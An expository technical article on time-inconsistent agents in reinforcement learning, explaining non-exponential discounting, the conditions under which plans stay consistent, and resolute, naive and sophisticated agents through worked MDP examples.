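# Modelling time-inconsistent agents in reinforcement learning and Markov decision processes

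## Discounted decisions and preference reversals

A time-inconsistent agent makes a plan and later prefers to abandon it, although it has learned nothing new. The agent may be a person who resolves on Monday to exercise on Friday but stays in bed when Friday comes, or a computer program whose way of weighing future rewards leads to the same kind of reversal. Economists have formally modelled such agents since the 1950s. Time-inconsistent agents are unusual in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from the rewards its actions bring, because the standard agent weighs delayed rewards in a way that prevents these reversals.

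### The standard decision problem

Reinforcement learning usually describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines an MDP with a finite set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a finite set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the agent's available actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, while other policies may also depend on what happened before.

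The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a weight for its delay. With the standard weights, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ..., where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected return from following the policy from state s. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. An optimal policy has the highest value in every state, and V* and Q* are its value function and Q-function.

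Suppose a farmer can sell a crate of fruit at the gate today for 5, which ends the decision process, or drive it to market, which earns nothing today. With probability 0.8 the truck arrives, and tomorrow the farmer can sell to shoppers for 10 or to a wholesaler for 2. With probability 0.2 the truck breaks down and the fruit spoils. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. We calculate the optimal values backwards from the last choice. At the market, the best action is to sell to shoppers, so V*(market) = 10. At the farm, Q*(farm, sell) = 5 and Q*(farm, drive) = 0 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) = 7.2. The optimal policy is therefore to drive to market and sell to shoppers.

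Real decision-makers are less reliable than that. A common model of them is softmax choice, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(αQ(s, a)). *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses this rule for all its agents. At α = 0 the agent picks at random, and as α grows it approaches perfect maximisation. With the two Q-values at the farm, the rule has the farmer drive to market 75% of the time at α = 0.5 and 90% at α = 1.

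The backward calculation is an instance of the Bellman equation:

V*(s) = maxₐ E[R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′)]

The best value of a state is the largest available sum of the next reward and γ times the best value of the state that follows. This recursion holds because γ is constant. The discounted sum of three rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂, can be written as r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂), where the bracket is the sum the agent would compute tomorrow, starting afresh. Today's agent and tomorrow's agent therefore rank tomorrow's options in the same order, so today's agent can take tomorrow's best value as given and look only one step ahead. With weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, the sum becomes r₀ + ½(r₁ + ⅔r₂). The bracket gives r₂ a weight of ⅔, but tomorrow's agent will give it ½. The two agents can therefore disagree about what to do tomorrow, and looking one step ahead is no longer enough.

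### Four discount functions

A discount function d(t) gives the weight of a reward that arrives t steps from now, with d(0) = 1. A constant discount factor γ, which gives d(t) = γ^t, is the norm in dynamic programming and reinforcement learning, as *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) justify this choice by reading 1 − γ as the chance that the agent dies at each step, and by noting that exponential weights have a finite sum and match a fixed interest rate. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) adds that discounting reduces the errors and variance that distant rewards bring into learning.

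One alternative to exponential discounting is hyperbolic discounting, whose weight at delay t, d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), falls steeply at first and slowly later. Another is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, with weights 1, βδ, βδ², ..., which is exponential discounting with an extra penalty β on every delayed reward. A third, constant-horizon discounting, gives full weight to every delay below some limit H and none to the rest. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead.

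| Delay t | Exponential (γ = 0.9) | Hyperbolic (k = 1) | Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.7, δ = 0.95) | Constant horizon (H = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.665 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.333 | 0.632 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.250 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.200 | 0.570 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.167 | 0.542 | 0 |

The ratio between neighbouring weights matters more than their size. In the exponential column, each weight is 0.9 times the one above it. In the hyperbolic column, the ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.83 by the last row, so each further step of delay reduces the weight by a smaller proportion. The quasi-hyperbolic ratio is 0.665 for the first step and 0.95 for every later one.

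The hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... also have an infinite sum, so policies that earn a steady reward forever all have infinite value and cannot be ranked by it. Skalse and Abate mostly avoid this problem by assuming that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. Lattimore and Hutter mention raising the denominator to a power slightly above one instead.

### A reversal worked through

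In the standard example, people choose between 100 dollars after 30 days and 110 dollars after 31. Many prefer the 110 at first but take the 100 when day 30 comes and the choice is between 100 dollars now and 110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 per day reproduces this reversal, which exponential discounting cannot do.

| Weights | Judged on | Value of 100 dollars | Value of 110 dollars | Choice |
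|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | today | 100/31 = 3.23 | 110/32 = 3.44 | 110 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | day 30 | 100/1 = 100 | 110/2 = 55 | 100 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | today | 100 × 0.95³⁰ = 21.46 | 110 × 0.95³¹ = 22.43 | 110 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | day 30 | 100 | 110 × 0.95 = 104.50 | 110 |

With k = 1, the hyperbolic agent values the two options equally nine days before the first payment, at 100/10 and 110/11. Before then it prefers to wait for the 110, and afterwards it prefers the 100. For other values of k above 0.1, the switch comes 10 − 1/k days before the first payment, which is five days at k = 0.2. Below k = 0.1 the agent always prefers the 110, so a hyperbolic agent does not reverse its preference in every choice.

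Time inconsistency is not the same as impatience. An exponential agent with γ = 0.5 per day is extremely impatient: on day 30 it values the 110 dollars at 55, exactly as the hyperbolic agent does. But its plan is consistent, because today it also values the later payment at 0.55 times the earlier one, and so already plans to take the 100. An inconsistent agent can also turn out more patient than it planned to be. A constant-horizon agent with H = 31 gives the 110 dollars no weight today, since they lie just outside its horizon, and so plans to take the 100. On day 30 it gives both payments full weight and waits for the 110.

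Quasi-hyperbolic weights isolate the more familiar conflict, in which the present gets extra weight. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, illustrate it with exercise that has an immediate cost c and a delayed benefit b. With δ = 1 for simplicity, β = 0.7, c = 8 and b = 10, exercising today is worth −8 + 0.7 × 10 = −1, so the person naps. Exercising tomorrow is worth 0.7 × (−8 + 10) = 1.4, so the person would commit to it today. But when tomorrow comes, exercising immediately is again worth −1, and the person naps again.

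### From Samuelson to Laibson

In 1937, Paul Samuelson set out the discounted utility model, in which a person values a stream of future satisfactions by their weighted sum, with exponential weights. Almost all economists had adopted it by the early 1980s, according to *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019). In 1955, Robert Strotz asked what happens with other weights. He treated a person as a series of selves, each in charge for a while and free to disagree with the previous self's plans. He showed that, among weights that depend on delay alone, only exponential ones always prevent such disagreement.

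Experimental support came from animals. In 1974 the psychologist George Ainslie gave pigeons a small, immediate portion of food for pecking a key and a larger, delayed portion for not pecking it. Most of them pecked on more than 95% of trials. Ainslie then added a second key, available earlier, that prevented the immediate option from appearing. Only three of the ten birds learned to peck it consistently, and they did not peck it when it had no such effect, but an exponential discounter would have no use for that key. Laboratory tests of human discounting descend from this kind of work. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* describes the basic design, in which an animal chooses, for example, between a lever that yields one food pellet immediately and another that yields two pellets after three seconds. Experimenters vary the amounts and delays to estimate a discount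 curve.

Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak first used the quasi-hyperbolic form in 1968 to describe how much people alive today care about their descendants. David Laibson applied it to a single person's life in 1997. It keeps the sharp drop in value between immediate and later rewards, and its mathematics is nearly as simple as that of exponential discounting. Economists call the resulting preference for immediate rewards present bias.

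### What people do

The cleanest evidence comes from rewards that people consume immediately. In an experiment that Read and van Leeuwen published in 1998, participants chose a snack a week ahead and were unexpectedly allowed to choose again when it arrived. Cohen and colleagues report that unhealthy snacks made up 51% of the advance choices and 83% of the immediate ones. A change in appetite cannot explain the whole shift, because Ericson and Laibson report that the unhealthy share also rose, from 26% to 70%, among participants who had recently eaten on both occasions. McClure and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2007 with squirts of juice for thirsty volunteers. About 40% took the earlier squirt when it was available immediately and the alternative came five minutes later, but about 20% did so when both were delayed by another twenty minutes.

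Most studies, however, offer money, and it is disputed whether choices about money measure present bias. Richard Thaler found in 1981 that people wanted annual returns of 20 to 30% to wait three to five years but 40 to 345% to wait a month, which looks hyperbolic. But people do not consume money the moment they receive it. Someone who can borrow and save has reason to compare the two payments at the going interest rate, whatever their taste for immediate pleasure, so their choice reveals little about that taste. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger tested both money and unpleasant work in a 2015 study and estimated β at 0.97 for money and 0.89 for work, where 1 means no present bias.

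Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, pooled 220 estimates from 28 articles that used the same method. People were present-biased on average, but estimates varied widely between studies, mainly with the type of reward, and showed signs of modest selective reporting in favour of present bias. Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, gave 13,629 people in 61 countries hypothetical choices about money. They found discounting in every country, and 54% of respondents showed at least one of the anomalies tested. Present bias was one of these, but no single anomaly appeared in much more than 40% of the sample, so preference reversals are widespread but not universal.

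Ericson and Laibson stress that a reversal in choices does not prove a reversal in preferences. A person who finds cake tempting only when it is on the table may know this and rank the options consistently, counting the temptation as a drawback. Promised rewards may also never arrive, and uncertainty about the size of that risk can make a fully consistent person's discounting look hyperbolic. Measured time preferences also predict behaviour outside the laboratory poorly, explaining less than 5% of the differences between people in almost all the cases that Cohen and colleagues review. The reversals are well established, but the hyperbolic curve is one convenient account of them, and its parameters are far from fixed features of human psychology.

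### Why reinforcement learning needs such agents

One reason to model inconsistent agents is to represent people correctly. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour, and it usually treats departures from optimal choice as random noise. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that allows only for noise may predict this person's smoking very well and still assign smoking a higher value than anything else. The discount function also matters when a system learns from people's stated comparisons. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) warns that a system that assumes different discounting from the person's may be unable to recover the policies that the person would consider best, though the paper presents its guidance on this as speculative.

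The other reason is theoretical. Much of reinforcement learning rests on the Bellman equation, so the exponential assumption is easy to overlook. *Decoupling Time and Risk* criticises an early attempt to bring hyperbolic discounting into deep reinforcement learning (which uses neural networks) for missing the need for policies that change with time. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) makes a related point about problems in continuous time: almost all learning methods there assume consistent preferences, and without them the goal is to learn an equilibrium among the agent's successive selves rather than an optimal policy. Skalse and Abate observe that "optimal" itself needs a new definition. In the dollar example, a hyperbolic agent that could bind itself today would wait for the $110, but if it were free to choose on day 30,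 it would take the $100. Each choice is the best one by the weights that apply when the agent makes it.

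## Which discount functions keep plans consistent

The hyperbolic agent in the dollar example changes its mind on day 30 because it reweighs the two payments and the new weights favour the earlier one. Whether an agent can reverse its choice depends on how its weights at different times compare. In *General Time Consistent Discounting* (2013), the journal version of their 2011 paper, Lattimore and Hutter worked out exactly which weights prevent reversals, a set that includes exponential weights and many others.

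### A column of weights for each self

The framework follows Strotz in treating the agent at each time step as a separate self. Let dₖ(t) be the weight that self k, the agent at step k, gives to a reward arriving at step t. Self k's weights form column k of the discount matrix. Entries with t < k are irrelevant because those rewards are already in the past. Multiplying a column by a positive number does not change self k's preferences between policies, because it scales the value of every policy equally.

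In Samuelson's model, every self applies the same discount function from its own present, so dₖ(t) = d(t − k) and each column is the previous one shifted down one row. Lattimore and Hutter call such a matrix sliding. Weights can instead depend on the date t or the agent's age. Children plan a few months ahead while adults plan for retirement, and a sliding matrix cannot represent that change.

The table below uses hyperbolic weights in both ways, with steepness κ = 1 (written κ because k now numbers the selves). Each self counts delay from its own step in the sliding half and from step 1 in the dated half.

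| Reward at step | Sliding: self 1 | Sliding: self 2 | Sliding: self 3 | Dated: self 1 | Dated: self 2 | Dated: self 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | 1 | – | – |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | – | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Self 1 has the same weights in both halves, so its weights alone cannot tell us whether the agent is consistent.

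### The characterisation theorem

Lattimore and Hutter call a discount matrix time-consistent if, in every environment, all selves have the same set of optimal policies. Their theorem states that this holds exactly when, for each k, there is a number αₖ > 0 such that

dₖ(t) = αₖd₁(t) for all t ≥ k.

In words, each self's weights must be a positive multiple of the first self's, from that self's own step onward.

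The condition is sufficient for consistent plans. If it holds, self k's value for any policy from step k on is αₖ times self 1's value for it, so the two selves rank the policies in the same order.

To prove the other direction, consider a choice between a reward of r at step t₁ and a reward of 1 at a later step t₂, with neither step before k. Self 1 prefers the earlier reward when r exceeds d₁(t₂)/d₁(t₁), and self k prefers it when r exceeds dₖ(t₂)/dₖ(t₁). If these ratios differ, we can set r halfway between them, and then one self prefers the earlier reward and the other prefers the later one. Consistency therefore requires equal ratios for every pair of steps, which makes self k's weights a fixed multiple of self 1's. Zero weights need a separate check because they can leave a ratio undefined. If only one self gives step t a positive weight, that self prefers a reward of 1 at step t to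 no reward, while the other is indifferent.

We can also use the proof to construct reversals. In the sliding half of the table, the ratio between steps 4 and 3 is 0.75 for self 1 and 0.5 for self 3, so we set r = 0.625, between these values. The agent can take a reward of r at step 3 or wait for a reward of 1 at step 4. Self 1 values these options at 0.208 and 0.25, so it plans to wait. Self 3 values them at 0.625 and 0.5, so it takes the smaller reward.

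Under this definition, indifference can be enough to make a matrix inconsistent. A constant-horizon agent with H = 1 cares only about the current reward, so self 1 has no preference about what happens at step 2 and no real plan to abandon. The matrix still counts as inconsistent because self 1 is indifferent between policies that self 2 ranks.

Strotz's result follows from comparing just the first two selves. In a sliding matrix, d₂(t+1) = d₁(t). Consistency requires d₂(t+1) = α₂d₁(t+1). Together these give

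d₁(t+1) = d₁(t)/α₂,

so each weight is the same multiple, γ = 1/α₂, of the one before, and the weights are exponential. Lattimore and Hutter keep all weights between 0 and 1, so γ cannot exceed 1, and γ = 1 means no discounting. *A Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Optimal Control Problem in an Infinite Time Horizon* (2025) gives the continuous-time counterpart.

### Weights that depend on the date

If the discount matrix need not be sliding, any sequence of weights is consistent as long as all selves apply it by date, so that dₖ(t) = d₁(t). Every consistent matrix has this form up to scaling. The table classifies Lattimore and Hutter's examples and also quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

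| Discounting | Self k's weight on step t | Slides? | Consistent? | Finite sum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | γ^(t−k), γ < 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t−k)) | yes | no | no |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 if t = k, then βδ^(t−k), β and δ < 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Constant horizon | 1 if t − k < H, otherwise 0 | yes | no | yes |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 if t < m, otherwise 0 | no | yes | yes |
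| Power | t^(−β), β > 1 | no | yes | yes |
| None | 1 | yes | yes | no |

Constant-horizon and fixed-lifetime agents both ignore rewards beyond a cut-off. The fixed-lifetime agent's cut-off stays at step m, while the constant-horizon agent's moves forward by one at each step. For a constant-horizon agent with H = 2, self 1 gives step 3 no weight and self 2 gives it full weight, so their columns cannot be proportional. The conflict is narrower under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, where selves 1 and 2 agree on every trade-off between rewards from step 3 onward and disagree only about how step 2 compares with later steps.

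An agent with the dated weights 1/t has consistent plans, even though it treats the same offer differently at different ages. Suppose its first day is the day of the dollar example. Like the hyperbolic agent, it plans to wait for the 110 dollars, but it does wait when day 30 comes, because it still uses its first-day weights. If on its first day someone offers it 100 dollars now or 110 tomorrow, it takes the 100. Its plan on that day already includes making the opposite choice on day 30.

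*Decoupling Time and Risk* handles hyperbolic discounting by counting delay from the start of the episode and letting the policy change with time. The paper describes this method as time-consistent, which is correct by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem if later selves also count delay from the start of the episode. If they instead count from their own present, as the people who changed their snack orders seem to have done, the policy is only the first self's plan, and later selves would abandon it given the chance.

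Power discounting is the most useful of the dated alternatives because the agent looks further ahead as it ages. Its horizon can be measured as the number of steps until at most half of the remaining weight is left. By this measure, an exponential agent with γ = 0.9 always has a horizon of seven steps, while a power agent with β = 2 has a horizon of about t steps at age t. Lattimore and Hutter want the horizon to grow because this encourages exploration. When the task is to choose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts, even an ideal Bayesian learner with exponential discounting eventually stops exploring, because the benefit of knowing more arrives too late to count. It may then settle on the wrong machine for good. With a more far-sighted discount function, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero under certain conditions.

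In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tested these ideas on an agent that knew its environment and could take 4 points immediately or work six steps for 1,000. With power discounting at β = 1.01, the agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, then a mix of both, and finally pursued only the large one. It never departed from the plan it had made one step earlier. Hyperbolic agents departed from theirs at only one of eleven values of κ. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees that an inconsistent matrix will cause a reversal in some environment, but not in every one.

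However, the experiment is weak evidence for growing foresight. Under the stated weights, 1,000 points at step 6 are worth about 164 at the start, while six small rewards are worth only about 10, so an exact planner would have pursued the large reward from the beginning. The agent planned by random sampling, and its long delay may come from that or from the code.

### When the weights have no finite sum

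The sum of the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... is infinite because 1/3 + 1/4 exceeds 1/2, as does the sum of the next four terms, then the next eight, and so on. Other values of κ change the scale, but the sum is still infinite. Raising the denominator to the power 1.1 brings the sum down to about 10.6 at κ = 1. This change makes values finite, but plans are still inconsistent because the weights still depend only on the delay from the present and are not exponential.

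Without a finite sum, an optimal policy may not exist, and a definition that compares sets of optimal policies then has nothing to compare. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an undiscounted example in which the agent should eventually take a certain action but always does better by waiting one more step. Similarly, in one of Lattimore and Hutter's environments, the agent can stop at the first step for a reward of 1/2, at the second for 2/3, at the third for 3/4 and so on, and receives nothing until it stops. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 values the first four options at 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583, so it stops at the third step. An undiscounted agent has no optimal policy, because stopping later is always better but never stopping yields nothing.

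The other repair is to restrict the environment. In the journal version of their paper, Lattimore and Hutter require that the largest expected reward any policy could still collect after step t tends to zero as t grows. The stopping problem violates this requirement, because a policy that has waited until a late step can still collect almost 1. Their 2011 condition, that each policy's own remaining value tends to zero, is too weak. The stopping problem satisfies it, because every policy either stops and collects nothing afterwards or never collects anything, yet no optimal policy exists. Ending every episode by a fixed step, as Skalse and Abate do, automatically satisfies the stronger requirement.

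### Varying discount factors and the Bellman equation

Consistent dated weights also preserve the backward calculation on which reinforcement learning relies. Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, separate two properties that exponential discounting combines. Let D(s, t) be the weight at time s of a reward at time t, scaled so that D(s, s) = 1. The first property is multiplicativity:

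D(s, t) = D(s, u)D(u, t) for s ≤ u ≤ t.

This is Lattimore and Hutter's condition in another form, because multiplying the weights at s by 1/D(s, u) gives the weights at u. The second property is that the weights depend only on delay. The Bellman recursion fails without the first property. It still holds without the second, but the best action in a state may then change with time. Ko and Huh say in their abstract that losing either property breaks standard dynamic programming. That is too strong when the weights are multiplicative, because losing the second property then removes only the guarantee of a stationary optimal policy.

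An agent that discounts only for the risk of death, for example, is consistent even if that risk changes with age. If S(t) is the chance of living to step t, an agent alive at step s weights a reward at step t by S(t)/S(s), its chance of surviving until then. These weights are multiplicative for any mortality curve.

Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, let the discount factor depend on the transition as well as the date. The weight of a reward is then the product of all the factors on the path to it, and the optimal values satisfy

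Q*ₜ(s, a) = E[r + γₜ₊₁(s, a, s′) maxₐ′ Q*ₜ₊₁(s′, a′)].

The only changes from the standard equation are that the values have a time index and that the discount factor is inside the expectation, because it depends on which state the agent reaches. Plans still stay consistent because, once the agent reaches step k, its path so far is fixed, and the product of the factors along that path multiplies every remaining reward equally. Chen and Allen prove that a deterministic optimal policy always exists. Single factors may exceed 1, as under a negative interest rate, provided the total weight stays bounded. Chen and Allen use "time consistency" in a different sense, to mean that the same action remains best in a state at all times, and their agents need not satisfy this condition.

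A changing discount factor can still cause reversals if each self discounts the whole future exponentially with its own current factor, as in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*. Suppose an agent has γ = 0.95 today and γ = 0.9 on day 30. Today it prefers the 110 dollars, but on day 30 it values them at 99 and takes the 100. If today's self had used 0.9 for the step from day 30 to day 31, it would have planned to take the 100. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* includes a model of this consistent kind, in which patience is a state variable that changes at random. The agent multiplies the successive factors together and takes expectations over future ones, so the Bellman equation holds. The same paper summarises Strotz as showing that time-variant discount rates imply inconsistency, but that is true only of rates that vary with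 delay.

Work on universal agents, idealised learners meant to succeed in a very broad class of environments, also allows general dated weights. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, present an agent that predicts its own returns directly instead of modelling its environment, and prove that it eventually comes close to optimal behaviour. Their main proof uses exponential discounting, and an appendix extends it to weights γ₁, γ₂, ... with a finite sum. Writing Γₜ for the total weight from step t onward, the value of a policy satisfies

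Vₜ = E[γₜrₜ + Γₜ₊₁Vₜ₊₁]/Γₜ.

The extension also requires the weights to shrink at least as fast as some exponential sequence, which excludes power discounting, since the ratio between its neighbouring weights approaches 1. Chen and Allen's infinite-horizon results exclude it too, because they require a single bound, valid at every step, on the total weight of the future relative to the current reward. For a power agent with β = 2, that total is about 1.6 at step 1 and 100 at step 100, and it keeps growing. The one-step ratio of dated hyperbolic weights also approaches 1, so *Decoupling Time and Risk* follows these weights only up to a chosen planning horizon, uses a stationary exponential policy after that, and proves a bound on the resulting error.

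## Three kinds of time-inconsistent agent

If all of an agent's selves rank plans in the same order, its discount weights determine what it does, apart from ties. If the selves disagree, its behaviour also depends on whose plan it follows and what each self expects later selves to do. Two agents with the same rewards and the same hyperbolic weights can therefore behave differently in the same environment.

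Economists usually assume that each self controls only its own action, as O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) explain in *Doing It Now or Later*. Each self's choice then depends on its beliefs about later selves. Strotz and later Pollak described two extreme cases, in which a self either knows exactly what later selves will prefer or wrongly believes that they will share its present preferences. Skalse and Abate turn both cases into policies for MDPs and add a third agent, whose first self chooses every action.

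### The gym example

Their example is a small deterministic MDP. At the start, the agent can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1, or go home, for 0. If it buys the membership, one step later it can exercise at the gym, for −16, or go home, for 0. If it exercises, it gets the benefits one step later, for a reward of 30, and the episode ends. Discounting is hyperbolic with k = 1, so rewards delayed by zero, one and two steps have weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

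| Plan | Value at the start | Value at the gym |
|---|---|---|
| Go home immediately | 0 | – |
| Buy, then go home | −1 | 0 |
| Buy, exercise and enjoy | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 |

The self at the start gives the benefits two-thirds as much weight as the effort, so it most wants to buy and exercise. The self at the gym gives them only half as much weight as the effort, so it prefers to go home.

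The resolute agent carries out the first self's best plan, so it buys a gym membership and exercises. The naive agent also buys one, because it expects to exercise, but at the gym it makes a new plan and goes home. The sophisticated agent knows at the start that it would not exercise if it bought a membership. Buying one and then going home is worth −1, so it goes home immediately.

The three agents behave differently only because the benefits of exercise are worth between 27 and 32. The first self wants to buy and exercise if the benefits are worth more than 27, but the self at the gym will exercise only if they are worth more than 32. Below 27 all three agents go home immediately, and above 32 all three buy and exercise.

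### Formal definitions

To state the definitions, we need to separate the moment at which a policy starts from the moment at which the agent judges it. Let h be a history, meaning the states and actions so far, and let r₀, r₁, r₂, ... be the rewards that follow it under a policy π. Define

Vₙ(h; π) = E[d(n)r₀ + d(n+1)r₁ + d(n+2)r₂ + ...].

This is the value of the policy after history h, as judged by the self n steps earlier. V₀ is the judgement of the self who is about to act. For exercising at the gym, V₀ = −16 + 30/2 = −1 and V₁ = −16/2 + 30/3 = 2. Similarly, Qₙ(h, a; π) is the value of taking action a after h and following π from then on. Skalse and Abate's definitions are then as follows:

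- A policy π is resolute if, after every history h, no other policy has a higher Vₙ(h), where n is the number of steps already taken.
- A policy π is naive if every action it might take after a history h is one that some policy with the highest possible V₀(h) might also take.
- A policy π is sophisticated if every action it might take after a history h maximises Q₀(h, a; π).

The resolute definition also covers histories that the first self's plan would avoid. If the agent reaches such a history, it continues as the first self would have considered best from there. It therefore behaves exactly like an agent that applies its weights by date, although its later selves would weigh the rewards differently.

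A naive agent carries out only the first action of each plan, then makes a new one. The resulting policy may be one that no self chose. In the gym example, the naive agent buys a membership and goes home, which is the worst of the three plans when evaluated from the start.

The sophisticated definition is circular because π is both the policy being tested and the prediction of later behaviour. This makes the agent's self-prediction correct, since each action must be best given what the agent will actually do afterwards. The whole policy does not have to be best for any self. In the gym example, the first self would gain if the agent both bought the membership and exercised, but neither self gains by changing only its own action. If only the first action changes, the agent pays for a membership it does not use, and if only the action at the gym changes, the self there loses 1.

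### Exponential agents are all three at once

Skalse and Abate prove that with exponential discounting, the sets of optimal, resolute, naive and sophisticated policies are identical. Part of the proof is immediate because exponential selves all rank plans in the same order. The first self and the current self therefore agree on the best continuation, and a naive agent's new plans never conflict with its old ones.

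Policy iteration is a standard algorithm that repeatedly changes a policy's actions to the best ones given the policy's current values, and stops when no single change helps. A sophisticated policy is one at which this algorithm would stop. With exponential discounting, such a policy is optimal because its values satisfy the Bellman equation. With hyperbolic discounting, the first self may still want to change the policy in two places at once, as in the gym example.

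An exponential agent with γ = 0.5 also values exercising at −1 once it is at the gym, but it never plans to exercise, because at the start it values buying and exercising at −1 − 0.5 × 16 + 0.25 × 30 = −1.5. It therefore goes home whether it is resolute, naive or sophisticated.

### Existence, and the need for a clock

All three kinds of policy exist in every episodic MDP (one whose episodes all end within a fixed number of steps), whatever the discount function. Skalse and Abate also show that each kind includes a deterministic policy, so the agent never needs to randomise.

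The resolute and naive agents each have a best plan because only finitely many deterministic plans fit within the limit. For the sophisticated agent, the proof works backwards. In states where every action ends the episode, the agent has no later selves to predict, so it takes the action with the highest reward. In states one step further from the end, every later choice is already known, so the agent can again choose the best action. Repeating this step covers all the states.

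Naive and sophisticated agents can also use stationary policies, because each of their selves counts delay from its own present, so two selves in the same state face the same problem. A resolute agent may need to know how much time has passed. Skalse and Abate show this with an MDP in which one state offers a reward of 2 immediately or 3 one step later. Some episodes begin in this state and others begin two steps before it.

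| Judged | Value of 2 | Value of 3 a step later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 2 | 3/2 = 1.5 | 2 |
| Two steps before arrival | 2/3 = 0.67 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3 |

A resolute agent takes the 2 if the episode began in this state but waits for the 3 if the episode began two steps earlier. No stationary policy can do both. The naive and sophisticated agents take the 2 every time. The resolute agent only needs to remember how many steps it has taken, not its whole history. If we include that count in the state, its policy becomes stationary.

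The fixed limit on episode length matters most for the sophisticated agent. Skalse and Abate prove that if the limit is removed but every policy still ends the episode eventually, a stationary sophisticated policy exists but may have to randomise. In their example, the agent can choose "down" for a reward of 100 after 29 more steps, or "up" for a reward of 1 now. After "up", the same choice returns two steps later with probability 0.99, and otherwise the episode ends.

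With hyperbolic weights, "down" is worth 100/30, or about 3.33. If the agent expects to choose "up" forever, "up" is worth about 3.01, so it should choose "down" now. If it expects to choose "down" next time, "up" is worth about 4.1, so it should choose "up" now and take the small reward first. Therefore, neither always choosing "up" nor always choosing "down" is sophisticated.

Skalse and Abate conclude that every sophisticated policy in this example must randomise, but their argument rules out only stationary deterministic policies. An agent that counts its visits can choose "up" 33 times and "down" on the 34th. If it ever departs from this plan, it starts the cycle again. On the 34th visit, choosing "up" and starting a new cycle would be worth about 3.326, slightly less than "down". On every earlier visit, "up" is worth more than 3.333. This deterministic policy therefore satisfies their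 definition of a sophisticated policy.

### The Q-functions

In an episodic MDP, the resolute agent's Q-function depends on the number of steps taken, t, as well as on the state and action:

Qᴿ(s, t, a) = E[d(t)R(s, a, s′) + max_π Vₜ₊₁(s′; π)].

It adds the next reward to the value of the best possible continuation, both weighted from the first self's point of view. Skalse and Abate's printed formula omits the weight d(t) on the next reward. That formula gives exercising at the gym a value of −16 + 10 = −6, so their resolute agent would go home, contrary to their description. Including the weight gives −8 + 10 = 2.

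The naive Q-function is the resolute one with the clock always at zero:

Qᴺ(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + max_π V₁(s′; π)].

No weight is missing here, because d(0) = 1. The maximum in this formula contains the naive agent's mistake. It is the value of the continuation that the current self would choose for its successors, and they may choose another. A sophisticated agent replaces the maximum with the value of what it will actually do. This gives the following values in the gym example:

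| Choice | Resolute | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: buy | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Start: go home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gym: exercise | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Gym: go home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The naive agent assigns the same values as the resolute agent at the start, because both plan for the initial self. At the gym, its values match the sophisticated agent's, because it has no later choices left to mispredict.

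A policy is resolute exactly when it always maximises Qᴿ, and naive exactly when it always maximises Qᴺ. No single function characterises sophisticated policies in this way. A later self may be indifferent between actions that matter to an earlier self, and different ways of breaking the tie can lead to different values.

The ordinary Bellman equation does not hold for these functions. It requires the best V₁ of a state to be a fixed multiple of its best V₀, but at the gym the best V₁ is 2 and the best V₀ is 0. A program for any of the three agents therefore has to track values at more than one delay.

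### Other names for these agents

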